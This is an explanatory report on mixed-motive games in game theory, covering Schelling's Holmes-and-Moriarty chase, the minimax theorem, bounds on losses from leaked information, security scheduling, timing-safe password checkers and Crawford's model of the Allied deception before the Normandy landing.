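# Mixed-motive games: how partial coordination exposes players to leaks and manipulation

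## Games of conflict, games of coordination and the mixture of the two

In a mixed-motive game, the players share some preferences about the outcome and disagree on others. In a wage negotiation, for example, the employer and the union both want to avoid a ruinous strike, but each wants a settlement that favours its own side. Alliances, arms control talks and the advice of a surgeon who earns a fee for operating have the same structure. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose best choice depends on what others decide, had its early successes with the simpler zero-sum game, or game of pure conflict. In a zero-sum game between two players, one player's gain is always the other's loss, and each can guarantee a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. In a mixed-motive game, insisting on such a guarantee usually means giving up gains from cooperation. To cooperate, players usually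 have to reveal something or rely on each other, and a partner whose interests partly conflict with theirs can exploit either.

The term "mixed-motive" comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). It describes the relation between the players, who are both partners and rivals, even if each knows exactly what he wants.

### One chase, three games

Schelling illustrates the three kinds of game with the chase in Arthur Conan Doyle's story "The Final Problem". Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Professor Moriarty are on separate trains, out of touch with each other, and each must decide whether to get off at Canterbury or ride on to Dover. In the game of pure conflict, Holmes wins a prize if they get off at different stations, and Moriarty wins it if they get off at the same one. In the game of pure coordination, both men win if they get off at the same station, whichever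 it is. In the mixed game, both are rewarded for meeting, but Holmes gains more if they meet at one station and Moriarty gains more if they meet at the other.

Game theorists write such situations as payoff tables, which list what each player receives for every combination of choices. Schelling gave no numbers for the story, so the table below uses small ones that fit it. Holmes's payoff comes first in each pair.

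| Holmes gets off at | Moriarty gets off at | Pure conflict | Pure coordination | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canterbury | Canterbury | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Canterbury | Dover | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Dover | Canterbury | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Dover | Dover | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |

Schelling suggested classifying games by plotting each outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on each axis. In pure conflict the points lie along a falling line, and in pure coordination along a rising one. A mixed game has at least one pair of points joined by a falling line and at least one pair joined by a rising line. The mixed game in the table has both. The line between the two meetings, (2, 1) and (1, 2), falls, and the line from a missed meeting, (0, 0), to either of them rises.

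A small change can turn a game of pure coordination or pure conflict into a mixed one. If one partner in a coordination game can threaten to spoil the result unless the other pays him, the two have a conflict. If one of two enemies can offer compensation, or threaten extra damage that would hurt both, they have something to bargain over. Schelling therefore treated pure conflict as a special case, one that even war would fit only if it were a war of extermination. In the preface to the 1980 edition, he recalled John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had served in Britain's postwar Labour government. Strachey knew that enemies could have common interests, but had wrongly assumed that one could separate those interests from the conflict and deal with each on its own.

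### Safety in pure conflict

In the pure-conflict version, Moriarty can work out any reason Holmes has for choosing a station. A fugitive in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* faces the same problem. He can cross a river by a safe bridge, by one where falling rocks kill 10 percent of those who cross, or by one where cobras kill 20 percent. His pursuer waits with a gun at the far end of one bridge. The safe bridge is the obvious choice, so she will expect him there, and he should risk the rocks instead. But she can work that out too, and the reasoning continues without end.

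Holmes can avoid being outguessed by using a mixed strategy, a plan that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If he tosses a fair coin, his expected payoff is 0 whether Moriarty goes to Canterbury or to Dover, and insight into Holmes's character can't improve Moriarty's chances. The coin toss is Holmes's maximin strategy, the one whose worst-case expected payoff is highest, and 0 is his safe payoff. If the fugitive's pursuer cares only whether he dies, his maximin strategy is to take the safe bridge about 30 percent of the time, the bridge under the rocks 33 percent and the bridge with the cobras 37 percent. He then survives about 60 percent of the time wherever she waits. He chooses the cobra bridge most often because she gains least by waiting there, since the cobras might have killed him anyway.

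John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this always works. Take any two-player zero-sum game in which each side has finitely many actions. Let $A$ be the table of one player's payoffs, and let $x$ and $y$ be the two players' mixed strategies. Then

$$\max_x \min_y \; x^{\top} A y \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^{\top} A y .$$

The left side is the most that the first player can guarantee himself, and the right side is the lowest payoff to which the second player can hold him. The minimax theorem states that the two are equal, so neither player can gain by outwitting an opponent who plays optimally. Von Neumann later said, in a remark that Schelling quotes, that he had thought nothing in the subject worth publishing until he had proved the theorem.

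When both players in such a game use maximin strategies, they are in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes an equilibrium as a prediction of every player's strategy in which each strategy is a best response to the others. Any other prediction would fail if the players believed it, because at least one of them would want to act differently.

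The protection depends on the zero-sum structure. Holmes's worst outcome is Moriarty's best, so preparing for the worst case is the same as preparing for a capable opponent. Holmes may forgo some winnings against a fool who always rides to Dover, but he forgoes nothing against a competent enemy and could publish his strategy without harm. As Schelling pointed out, suggestions, threats and promises therefore have no role in a game of this kind. Any influence they had would hurt one of the players, who could block it by playing his maximin strategy.

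### The price of meeting

In the mixed game, the two men have a reason to meet. There are three equilibria: both go to Canterbury, both go to Dover, or both choose at random, each going to his preferred station with probability 2/3. A telegram from Moriarty saying "Getting off at Dover, cannot receive a reply" would have been useless in the pure-conflict game. In the mixed game, if Holmes believes it, he does best to go to Dover and accept the smaller prize.

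Holmes's safe payoff is the highest expected payoff he can guarantee himself whatever Moriarty does. If Holmes goes to Canterbury with probability p, he expects 2p when Moriarty goes there and 1 − p when Moriarty goes to Dover. The lower of these is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/3, where both are 2/3. Holmes therefore guarantees himself an expected 2/3 by going to Dover, the station he likes less, with probability 2/3.

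| Holmes's strategy | Payoff if Moriarty goes to Canterbury | Payoff if Moriarty goes to Dover | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin: Canterbury with probability 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Mixed equilibrium: Canterbury with probability 2/3 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Concede: always Dover | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Insist: always Canterbury | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |

The last column shows each player's vulnerability, a simple measure of exposure equal to the safe payoff minus the worst payoff that the player's actual strategy could bring. If Holmes concedes the station, he gets 1 instead of the safe 2/3 as long as Moriarty turns up at Dover, but he risks getting 0. His vulnerability is therefore 2/3, all of what he could have guaranteed himself.

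The mixed equilibrium does poorly by this measure. Holmes's average payoff is 2/3, the same as with the safe strategy, because the two men miss each other five times in nine, but he is exposed if Moriarty departs from the equilibrium. Myerson gives a starker example, in which two islanders find the same piece of property. If one claims it and the other defers, the claimant gets 9 and the other gets 0. If both claim it, they fight and get −1 each, and if both defer, they get 0. In the mixed equilibrium, each claims with probability 9/10 and has an expected payoff of 0, which deferring would guarantee. To secure the 9, the islanders need a shared expectation about who owns what, so they must rely on each other, as Holmes and Moriarty must.

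Vulnerability is a crude measure and easy to overinterpret, because it shows how bad the outcome could be but not how likely that outcome is. In pure conflict the distinction hardly matters, since an opponent who can inflict the worst outcome wants to. In the mixed game, Moriarty also gets 0 when the two men miss each other, so he would cause that outcome only by mistake, out of spite, or to carry out a threat. A player can be vulnerable even when there is no conflict. In the pure coordination game, Holmes can secure 1/2 by tossing a coin, so if he always goes to Dover, his vulnerability is 1/2.

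*Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that mixed games are better thought of as ultra-competitive than as a midpoint between competition and cooperation, because a player in a zero-sum game can just play minimax. That seems right about the players' exposure but too pessimistic about their results. Either meeting leaves both men with more than their safe payoffs, which two competent players of a zero-sum game can never achieve.

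### What can leak, and who gains

"Leakage" can mean that Holmes gives away any of three things, and it matters a great deal which. He could reveal a fact, such as that he has a boat waiting at Dover. He could also reveal his strategy, such as that he decides by tossing a fair coin, or the action he has drawn from it, such as that the coin came up heads and he has bought a ticket to Canterbury.

In the pure-conflict game, Holmes loses nothing if his maximin strategy leaks, but if the action he has drawn leaks, his payoff falls from an expected 0 to a certain −1. Even partial information about the coin toss lowers his expected payoff. This is why Schelling insisted that a player who randomizes still needs secrecy. The player has to keep the enemy away from the device that makes the choice, any record of the result, and any preparations the result requires.

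In a mixed game, a leak that would ruin a player in pure conflict can double his payoff. Suppose Moriarty plays safe by choosing Canterbury with probability 2/3, and Holmes finds out. Holmes goes to Canterbury every time and doubles his expected payoff to 4/3, while Moriarty's stays at 2/3. Now suppose Holmes also learns which station Moriarty has drawn. Holmes follows him there, so they always meet. Holmes's expected payoff rises to 5/3, and Moriarty's rises from 2/3 to 4/3.

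Schelling wrote of pure conflict and pure coordination that "in one the premium is on secrecy, in the other on revelation." Mixed games reward both, often within a single encounter. In a limited war, a government wants the enemy to understand which limits it will observe, but within those limits it may still send out its aircraft at random times. Schelling wrote that a player in a mixed game often cares more about making the other side anticipate his play correctly than about disguising it.

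In one of Schelling's stories, two parachutists must find each other after their plane fails. If one of them had idly remarked, before the trouble began, that he would head for the highest hill if he ever had to meet somebody down there, both will now go to the hill. The other man goes even if he hates climbing and had been about to say so, because there is no rival proposal. The speaker gets his way because he revealed his plan. Game theorists study the deliberate form of this as commitment, which means fixing one's strategy in advance where the other player can see and believe it. They call the best payoff a player can get this way the Stackelberg value.

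The information that persuades an enemy can also help him. Schelling called this a tantalizing dilemma. To convince an enemy that it has a weapon that can beat his defences, a government may have to demonstrate the weapon, which helps him prepare against it. Stationing troops in a disputed area is evidence that a country will fight for it, but also reveals the troops' position to the enemy.

Schelling describes an experiment by O. K. Moore and M. I. Berkowitz whose rules create this bind. Two teams of three play a zero-sum game against each other. Teammates sit apart and can talk only by telephone, but all six telephones are on one line, and nobody may arrange a code beforehand. The other team therefore hears whatever a player tells his teammates. If the players stayed silent, they would reveal nothing to their opponents but would have no hope of coordinating with their teammates.

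### Dishonest enemies

Holmes and Moriarty have only each other's choices to guess. But in many contests one side holds a fact and the other tries to get at it, as a customs officer does with a smuggler or an interrogator with a spy. In *Strategic Interaction* (1969), the sociologist Erving Goffman called these contests "expression games". The observer tries to judge how reliable the other person's words and behaviour are as evidence, including the signals that person gives unintentionally. Both sides fake evidence, and both try to find out what is real. Goffman drew heavily on espionage, but as Gary Marx notes, he meant his ideas to apply more widely. Whether the medium is an electronic transmission, a smoke signal or a face, the person seeking information has to allow for a rival who is managing the impression.

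In this report, an assessment game is a contest in which one side tries to find out what the other hides, and it is zero-sum unless some common interest is explicit. A common interest changes how an observer should interpret a message. Goffman encountered that problem at a 1964 conference on strategic interaction sponsored by the University of California, Berkeley. *Erving Goffman as Sorcerer's Apprentice* (Jaworski, 2019) reconstructs the exchange from the published proceedings. The organisers had wanted to concentrate on mixed-motive games, but Goffman proposed that analysts should instead begin "with pure strategy between implacable, ungovernable, dishonest enemies, and work back".

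Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND Corporation strategist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, asked why. He thought Goffman was ignoring the possibility that people want to coordinate and tell the truth even during a conflict. For example, a stranger near you might shout "Look out!", and you turn and see a lion. Goffman replied that this was the classic trick in westerns, where the man who wants to shoot you says there is something behind you. Ellsberg answered that people are not always in a gunfight.

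Ellsberg's example is stronger than it first looks, because the listener does not have to trust the speaker. The shout only directs his attention to the lion, which he can see for himself. Goffman's answer is also stronger than it looks, because a message that anyone can verify may still be a trap if the sender wants the listener to check it. Checking exposes the listener, who has to take his eyes off the gunman to look for the lion.

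The session's chairman lost patience, called Goffman a sorcerer's apprentice and asked Schelling, the sorcerer, to straighten him out. Schelling said he was sympathetic to Goffman's style of sorcery. In the discussion that followed, he gave the example of a householder who hears a burglar downstairs. The householder may throw his gun out of the window, unseen, so that no gunfight can start. This changes what he can do without influencing the burglar, whereas showing the burglar the gun is meant to influence him. Schelling said an act cannot be a wholly strategic move in his sense unless the person making it intends somebody to know about it.

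Goffman's starting point, assuming the worst of everyone, is useful because it identifies the safe payoff, which is the right baseline for judging whether reliance is worth its risk. But if Holmes always assumes the worst, his average payoff stays at 2/3. If he believes Moriarty's telegram and goes to Dover, he does better on average when the chance of finding Moriarty there is above 2/3. In these terms, Ellsberg and Goffman were disagreeing about a probability, and there is no reason to expect that probability to be the same on a savannah as on the street of a western town.

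Goffman also asked what could raise that probability, or why anyone should give weight to what anyone says. His simplest answer in 1964 was an enforcement system that holds people responsible for their words, as an auction house does when someone raises a hand. By 1969, as Jaworski shows, he had moved some way towards Ellsberg's view. He now thought the main enforcement came from standards people had absorbed along with language, including the importance of telling the truth and of having a reputation for it.

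## What a leak costs in hide and seek

A hider picks one of 100 boxes, and a seeker may open one of them. The hider scores 1 if the seeker opens the wrong box and 0 otherwise, and the seeker loses whatever the hider scores. The hider's maximin strategy is to choose each box with probability 1/100, which gives him a 99% chance of winning whichever box the seeker opens. The seeker can limit the hider's chance to 99% by opening a box at random, so the value of the game is 0.99.

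A hider who plays his maximin strategy could publish his probabilities without loss, as Holmes could with his coin toss, because the strategy earns at least the value of the game against every action the seeker has. Other strategies don't guarantee this. If the hider uses box 7 one time in ten, a seeker who finds out can look there and cut the hider's chance of winning from 0.99 to 0.90.

### Why talk changes nothing

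Suppose the hider and seeker can talk before the seeker opens a box, and the hider calls out "I'm in box 12". This is cheap talk, which *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) defines as plain, unmediated conversation that binds nobody and does not directly affect the payoffs. In this game, there is a short proof of Schelling's point that persuasion has no role in pure conflict.

Let v be the value of the game to the hider, and let u be his expected payoff in some equilibrium of the game with talk. The hider could ignore the conversation and play his maximin strategy, which would earn him at least v. In equilibrium he can't gain by switching, so u ≥ v. The seeker could also ignore the conversation and play his own maximin strategy, which would hold the hider to at most v. The seeker can't gain by switching either, so u ≤ v. Therefore u = v, no matter how long the players talk or what they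 say.

The argument also applies to a player with private information. He can keep his messages from revealing anything by choosing them without regard to what he knows, and the listener then can't do better than act on her prior beliefs. *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides (Wolitzky, 2024), gives the result for a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who acts. If their interests are exactly opposed, every equilibrium gives both of them what they would get from "babbling", in which the messages are uninformative.

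The word "exactly" matters because, as Wolitzky points out, the result does not extend to players who merely rank the outcomes in opposite orders. Suppose each player values a win at 3, a draw at 2 and a loss at 0. Their rankings are opposite, since one player's win is the other's loss, but both would prefer a certain draw to a coin toss between winning and losing, which is worth 1.5 on average. They have a common interest in avoiding the gamble, so the proof no longer applies.

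The proof also assumes equilibrium, so it doesn't apply to a naive seeker. If he believes the hider and opens box 12, he loses even the one-in-a-hundred chance he would have had by guessing at random.

### Seven questions about a hundred boxes

The hider's main danger is that the seeker learns something about which box the hider has drawn. In *Adversarial leakage in games*, Alon, Emek and colleagues (2013) worked out how much a player can lose from such a leak. They were motivated partly by industrial espionage, and they started from the observation that the maximin strategy relies on a random draw that everyone assumes is private.

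In the model, a defender plays a zero-sum game against an opponent and receives a payoff of 1 for winning or 0 for losing. The defender chooses a mixed strategy, and the opponent chooses b yes-or-no questions about the defender's action. The defender then draws his action. The opponent learns the true answers, which give him b bits of information, and picks his reply.

The model has two versions, which differ in who commits first. In the strong version, the opponent sees the defender's probabilities before choosing his questions. In the weak version, the opponent must choose his questions first, and the defender sees them before choosing his probabilities.

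In the strong version with 100 boxes and one question, the seeker might ask whether the hider is in boxes 1 to 50, then open box 1 after a yes and box 51 after a no. He finds the hider if the hider is in either of those two boxes, which has a probability of 2/100. He would do just as well to ask "Is it box 1?" and open box 1 after a yes and box 2 after a no, because he would again find the hider in either of two boxes.

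With b yes-or-no questions, there are 2^b possible sets of answers, and the seeker can choose in advance which box to open for each set. A leak of b bits therefore helps him exactly as much as being allowed to open 2^b boxes. Six bits cover 64 boxes, and seven would cover up to 128, which is more than there are.

| Bits leaked | Boxes covered in the strong version | Hider's winning chance, strong version | Hider's winning chance, weak version |
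|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The last column follows from a rule that Alon and colleagues give for the weak version. Once the defender knows the questions, he should group his actions by the answers they would produce, pick the group in which he is safest, and play the maximin strategy within it. If the seeker commits to asking "Is it box 1?", the hider avoids box 1 and hides at random among the other 99, so the answer is always no and the seeker learns nothing. The seeker does better by splitting the boxes as evenly as he can. Six questions split them into 64 groups, at least one of which must contain two or more boxes, so the hider can still win half the time.

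The minimax theorem implies that it makes no difference which player sees the other's probabilities first, unless the drawn action leaks. When six bits leak, a hider who sees the questions before he chooses his probabilities wins 50 percent of the time instead of 36.

### The threshold

The boxes are a special case of two general bounds. Take any win-or-lose game of this kind with value 1 − ε, and let $v_b$ be the best the defender can do in the strong version when b bits leak. Then

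$$1-2^{b}\varepsilon \;\le\; v_b \;\le\; (1-\varepsilon)^{2^{b}} .$$

The lower bound holds if the defender plays his maximin strategy. Against that strategy, any single reply beats the drawn action with probability at most ε. A leak of b bits lets the opponent choose among 2^b prepared replies, and he can win only if at least one of them beats the drawn action. This happens with probability at most 2^b times ε.

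For the upper bound, let q be the value 1 − ε and take any strategy for the defender. Because the value is q, the opponent has a reply that beats the defender's draw with probability at least 1 − q. He sets aside the actions this reply beats. The remaining actions, with their probabilities rescaled to add to 1, form another mixed strategy, so some reply beats at least a share 1 − q of that one too. After 2^b rounds, at most q^(2^b) of the original probability is left unbeaten. The opponent uses his b questions to find out in which round he set aside the action the defender has drawn, then gives that round's reply. He needs to know the defender's probabilities to sort the actions this way, which is why the argument applies to the strong version.

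Each extra leaked bit squares the upper bound on the defender's chance of winning. If the game starts at even odds, one bit cuts that chance to at most 1/4, two bits to 1/16 and three to 1/256. Neither bound can be improved much. The hider's results in the 100 boxes match the lower bound exactly. Alon and colleagues filled large payoff tables with wins and losses at random to show that some games come close to the upper bound. For a game with a value of 0.99, six leaked bits leave the defender with a chance of winning between 0.36 and 0.53.

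Together, the two bounds produce a sharp threshold at about log₂(1/ε) bits. Well below it, 2^b times ε is small and the defender is nearly as safe as before, but above it his chance of winning is at most about $e^{-2^b\varepsilon}$, which quickly becomes negligible. Each bit doubles the number of prepared replies, so it takes only a few bits to get from one side to the other. If a defender would lose one time in a million without a leak, the threshold is about 20 bits. Whatever the details of the game, he still wins at least 93 percent of the time after a leak of 16 bits, but at most about 0.02 percent of the time after 23. The hider has to double the number of boxes to make up for each additional bit.

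The opponent rarely needs to identify the defender's action to win. Suppose the defender has a million actions and the value of the game is 1/2. Identifying one of them takes 20 bits, but the opponent needs only 5 to win every time. If the defender draws uniformly, his chance of winning must be a whole number of millionths. With five bits leaked, that chance is at most (1/2)^32, which is far below one millionth, so it must be 0. The opponent therefore has a set of 32 replies that between them beat all million actions. These replies work whatever the defender's probabilities, so the weak version does not protect him here.

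Alon and colleagues proved that in some large games of the weak version, the defender loses almost nothing until the number of leaked bits comes close to log₂ log₂ m, where m is the number of his actions. If a few more bits leak, he loses everything.

Real leaks are often less reliable than true answers to questions. Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024), in *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that when an opponent knows a player's strategy and sees the drawn action through noise, the payoff lies between the value without a leak and the payoff when the opponent sees the action perfectly. In the chase from "The Final Problem", suppose Moriarty bribes a ticket clerk whose report of Holmes's station is right 70 percent of the time. If Holmes tosses his fair coin and Moriarty follows the report, Holmes's expected payoff falls from 0 to −0.4. It would fall to −1 if the clerk were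 always right.

### Planning for a leak

In the 100-box game, the maximin strategy is still best when bits leak in the strong version. That is partly luck, since Alon and colleagues constructed a game with a value of 1/2 in which a single leaked bit ruins the maximin strategy.

The opponent in this game has 14 replies, in two sets of seven. The defender has two broad actions. One wins against every reply in the first set and loses to every reply in the second, and the other does the reverse. His only maximin strategy is to toss a fair coin between them, which wins half the time, but an opponent who learns the result of the toss can always beat him. The defender also has seven narrower actions. Each wins against only six of the 14 replies, but for any two replies, at least one of the seven actions wins against both. If he picks one of these seven at random, he wins 3/7 of the time without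 a leak and at least 1/7 of the time if one bit leaks. Compared with the coin toss, this lowers his chance of winning by 1/14 if nothing leaks and raises it by at least 1/7 if one bit does.

A similar problem arises for the police and airport authorities who use game theory to schedule guards. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two guards and four targets. If the attacker strikes target 1 or 2, the defender gets 1 if it is guarded and −2 if it is not. For targets 3 and 4, the payoffs are 2 and −1. Without a leak, the defender should guard each of the first two targets with probability 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/3. The defender's expected payoff is then 0 wherever the attacker strikes.

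Many ways of assigning the guards produce those probabilities, and without a leak they are equally good. The simplest is to guard targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3, and targets 3 and 4 otherwise. Now suppose the attacker can see whether anyone is guarding target 1. If someone is, he knows that targets 3 and 4 are empty and strikes one of them. If nobody is, he strikes target 1. The defender's expected payoff drops from 0 to −4/3.

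The best defence against this leak is to always keep one guard at target 1. The other goes to target 2 with probability 5/9 and to targets 3 and 4 with probability 2/9 each. The attacker always sees a guard at target 1, so he learns nothing by looking, and the defender's expected payoff is −1/3. The hider uses the same trick in the weak version by making sure that the answer to "Is it box 1?" is always no. The trick works only if the defender knows where he is leaking. Even then, Xu and colleagues found that a key step in computing the best schedule is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method solves every case. That step becomes manageable when only a few targets can leak.

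Suppose a player plays a zero-sum game many times, and the opponent secretly sees some of the coin tosses the player uses to randomize. According to a theorem in *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017), the player can secure the same average payoff as if he knew which tosses the opponent had seen and could discard them. His payoff depends on how much of his randomness is still secret, and he can extract that randomness without knowing which tosses leaked.

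### When the secret is the prize

In hide and seek, information is only a means of winning, but for someone protecting a password, the leak itself is the loss. *Information Leakage Games* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2017) analyses zero-sum games in which the payoff measures how much the attacker learns. One simple measure is the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try.

In one example, a user sends a secret bit to a server, an attacker supplies a second bit, and the attacker then intercepts the result. The server has two programs. One returns 0 if the two bits agree and 1 if they differ, and the other returns the opposite. An attacker who knows which program ran can work out the secret with certainty, so every entry in the payoff table is 1. Ordinarily a random mixture of actions is worth the average of its parts, which would also be 1. But if the user picks the program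 by tossing a fair coin and hides the toss from the attacker, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. The attacker can then only guess, with a 1/2 chance of being right. The user still knows which program ran, so he can interpret the output.

To state the general rule, let V(C) be the attacker's chance of guessing the secret after he sees the output of program C, and let the defender run program $C_i$ with probability $\mu_i$. Then

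$$V\Big(\sum_i \mu_i C_i\Big) \;\le\; \sum_i \mu_i\, V(C_i).$$

The left side is the attacker's chance if he can't see which program the defender drew, and the right side is his chance if he can. The inequality holds because an attacker who sees the draw can ignore it, so seeing it can't make him worse off. The payoff is therefore a convex function of the defender's probabilities instead of a simple average. Von Neumann's theorem covers such functions, so these games still have equilibria.

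The point at which the attacker sees the draw also matters. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018) compares the possibilities in a small game where the attacker's chance of guessing a secret bit depends on the defender's program and the attacker's input.

| | Attacker enters 0 | Attacker enters 1 |
|---|---|---|
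| Defender runs program 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Defender runs program 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

If the attacker sees the program before choosing his input, he picks the input that reveals everything and succeeds with probability 1. If he chooses his input without knowing the program but can tell which one ran by the time he reads the output, perhaps from its running time, the defender can limit his chance to 4/5. If he never finds out, his chance is 5/7. Choosing the program at random therefore keeps the attacker from knowing which input to choose and also makes the output harder to interpret. If the attacker learns the program after choosing his input but before interpreting the output, the defender keeps only the first benefit. If instead the defender sees the attacker's input before choosing a program, and keeps his own choice hidden, he can limit the attacker's chance to 1/2.

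Password checkers are a practical example of how hidden randomness can be useful. A quick checker compares the entry with the password one bit at a time and stops at the first mismatch. An attacker who times it learns how many bits matched before the first mismatch. The standard remedy is to check every bit even after a mismatch, but this is slow. For a random password of any length, the quick checker needs fewer than two comparisons on average.

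Alvim and colleagues instead had the checker compare the bits in a random order that the attacker doesn't see. In their example with three-bit passwords, some much more likely than others, an attacker who doesn't probe the checker guesses right with probability 0.44. Against any fixed order, the attacker can choose an entry that raises this to 0.93. If the defender draws all six orders with equal probability, the attacker can reach at most 0.66. The slow checker gives only the same protection in the worst case, since the attacker can always try the most likely password, and the random order keeps the speed of the quick checker.

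## False messages between enemies in the Normandy landing of 1944

In the months before landing in Normandy on 6 June 1944, the Allies repeatedly sent the Germans false signs that they would invade near Calais. The Germans acted on these signs and kept doing so for weeks after the landing. The argument about the hider and the seeker, however, implies that a general in a pure conflict loses nothing by ignoring whatever his enemy tells him.

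### The phantom army

Calais was the obvious target because the sea crossing from Dover was the shortest. According to English Heritage's *D-Day's Bodyguard*, the planners of the deception, Operation Fortitude South, set out to reinforce the Germans' existing expectation of a landing there. They invented a First US Army Group in south-east England under General George Patton, the American field commander the Germans feared most. They gave it dummy landing craft made of scaffolding, canvas and empty barrels, and signallers sent fake radio traffic around the clock.

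*Agent GARBO*, MI5's history of its best-known double agent, puts the phantom force at 11 divisions, or 150,000 men. Garbo was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who German intelligence believed was running a spy ring in Britain. He and his case officer, Tomás Harris, had invented all 27 of his sub-agents. On 9 June, three days after the landing, Garbo reported that Patton's army had not moved and that Normandy was a diversion for a coming assault on Calais. The Germans kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions near Calais throughout July and August. Their commander, Gerd von Rundstedt, rejected Erwin Rommel's proposal to send divisions from there to Normandy.

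It is hard to say how much of this the deception caused, since Hitler had favoured Calais all along. He also sensed as early as March that Normandy was a likely target, but Ward notes in *D-Day bodyguard of deception was needed to protect the plan* that Hitler only spread the defences thinner. The deception probably mattered most after 6 June, when the Germans were already facing one invasion and still held back troops for another.

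### Simple and sophisticated players

In *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003), the economist Vincent Crawford tried to explain why such lies succeed. He asked why the Germans gave weight to signs that an enemy could easily fake. He also asked why the Allies, if they expected the Germans to believe them, didn't pretend to be going to Normandy and instead attack Calais, the better prize.

Crawford's 2001 slides of the same title set out the game. The Allies choose where to attack and the Germans choose where to defend. An attack on a defended place gains nothing, an attack on undefended Normandy gains 1, and an attack on undefended Calais gains a, which is greater than 1. The Germans lose whatever the Allies gain. With Crawford's illustrative value of a = 1.4, the Allies' payoffs are:

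| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | 0 | 1.4 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 1 | 0 |

The Germans' maximin strategy is to defend Calais with probability 7/12 and Normandy with probability 5/12. They then lose 0.58 on average wherever the Allies attack.

Before the attack, the Allies send a free message, either "Calais" or "Normandy". If both sides are rational and know it, the message has no effect. Crawford therefore assumed that some attackers and defenders follow simple rules, each of which makes sense against a particular kind of opponent.

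| Simple player | Rule | Opponent the rule suits |
|---|---|---|
| Believer | Defend the place the attacker names | An honest attacker |
| Liar | Say "Normandy", attack Calais | A believer |
| Inverter | Defend the place the attacker does not name | A liar |
| Truth-teller | Say "Calais", attack Calais | An inverter |

Both kinds of simple attacker, the liar and the calculating truth-teller, attack Calais because it is the larger prize and each is sure that he has fooled the defender.

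The other players are sophisticated. They are rational and know how common each type is, but they can't tell which type they are facing.

### When the lie works

Suppose 45 percent of defenders are believers, 15 percent are inverters and 40 percent are sophisticated. Among attackers, 60 percent are liars, 20 percent are truth-tellers and 20 percent are sophisticated. In equilibrium, every sophisticated attacker says "Calais" and attacks Normandy, as the Allies did.

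A sophisticated defender defends Calais whatever he hears. If he hears "Normandy", the attacker is lying and will land at Calais. If he hears "Calais", the attacker is equally likely here to be a truth-teller bound for Calais or a sophisticated attacker bound for Normandy. Defending Normandy would then lose him 1.4 half the time, or 0.7 on average, while defending Calais would lose him 1 half the time, or 0.5 on average.

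A sophisticated attacker can work this out, and he compares four plans:

| Message | Attack | Defenders who leave the target open | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Calais" | Normandy | Believers and sophisticated defenders | 0.85 |
| "Normandy" | Calais | Believers | 0.63 |
| "Normandy" | Normandy | Inverters and sophisticated defenders | 0.55 |
| "Calais" | Calais | Inverters | 0.21 |

His best plan earns 0.85, compared with 0.58 in the game without messages.

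More generally, let b and i be the shares of believers and inverters among defenders, with b greater than i. If sophisticated defenders always guard Calais, saying "Calais" and attacking Normandy succeeds against everyone except the inverters, so it gains 1 − i. Saying "Normandy" and attacking Calais succeeds only against believers, so it gains ab. The attacker does better with the false threat to Calais when

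$$ab + i < 1.$$

Let s and t be the shares of sophisticated players and truth-tellers among attackers. A sophisticated defender who hears "Calais" keeps defending it as long as

$$s < at.$$

If he defended Normandy, he would lose a to each truth-teller. By staying at Calais, he loses only 1 to each sophisticated attacker.

Crawford worked out the case in which believers are three times as common as inverters, and liars three times as common as truth-tellers:

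| Believers among defenders | Sophisticated attackers | What a sophisticated attacker does | How a sophisticated defender fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 58% | Any share | Says "Normandy", attacks Calais | Never loses |
| Under 58% | Under 26% | Says "Calais", attacks Normandy | Loses to every sophisticated attacker |
| 42% to 58% | Over 26% | Randomises his message, attacks the place he did not name | Better than simple defenders, by a smaller margin |
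| Under 42% | Over 26% | Randomises both message and target | No better than simple defenders |

Crawford thought the ranges in the second row were plausible, but he assumed the three-to-one ratios rather than measuring them. With other shares, the model predicts the opposite of what the Allies did, so Fortitude alone is weak evidence for it.

In the last row, the sophisticated players randomise, which cancels any gain from fooling simple players, and everyone's average payoff is the same as it would be without messages. Believers therefore do as well as anyone else, which would explain how they could survive in a population that has had time to learn.

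If inverters outnumber believers, the roles of truth and falsehood switch. A sophisticated attacker who wants to land in Normandy then says so.

The model also gives a reason for not pretending to go to Normandy. Simple attackers always go to Calais, so a sophisticated defender will leave it open only if he has good reason to think he faces a sophisticated attacker bound for Normandy. An attacker who wants to beat both this defender and those who believe his message therefore has to choose Normandy, the less valuable target.

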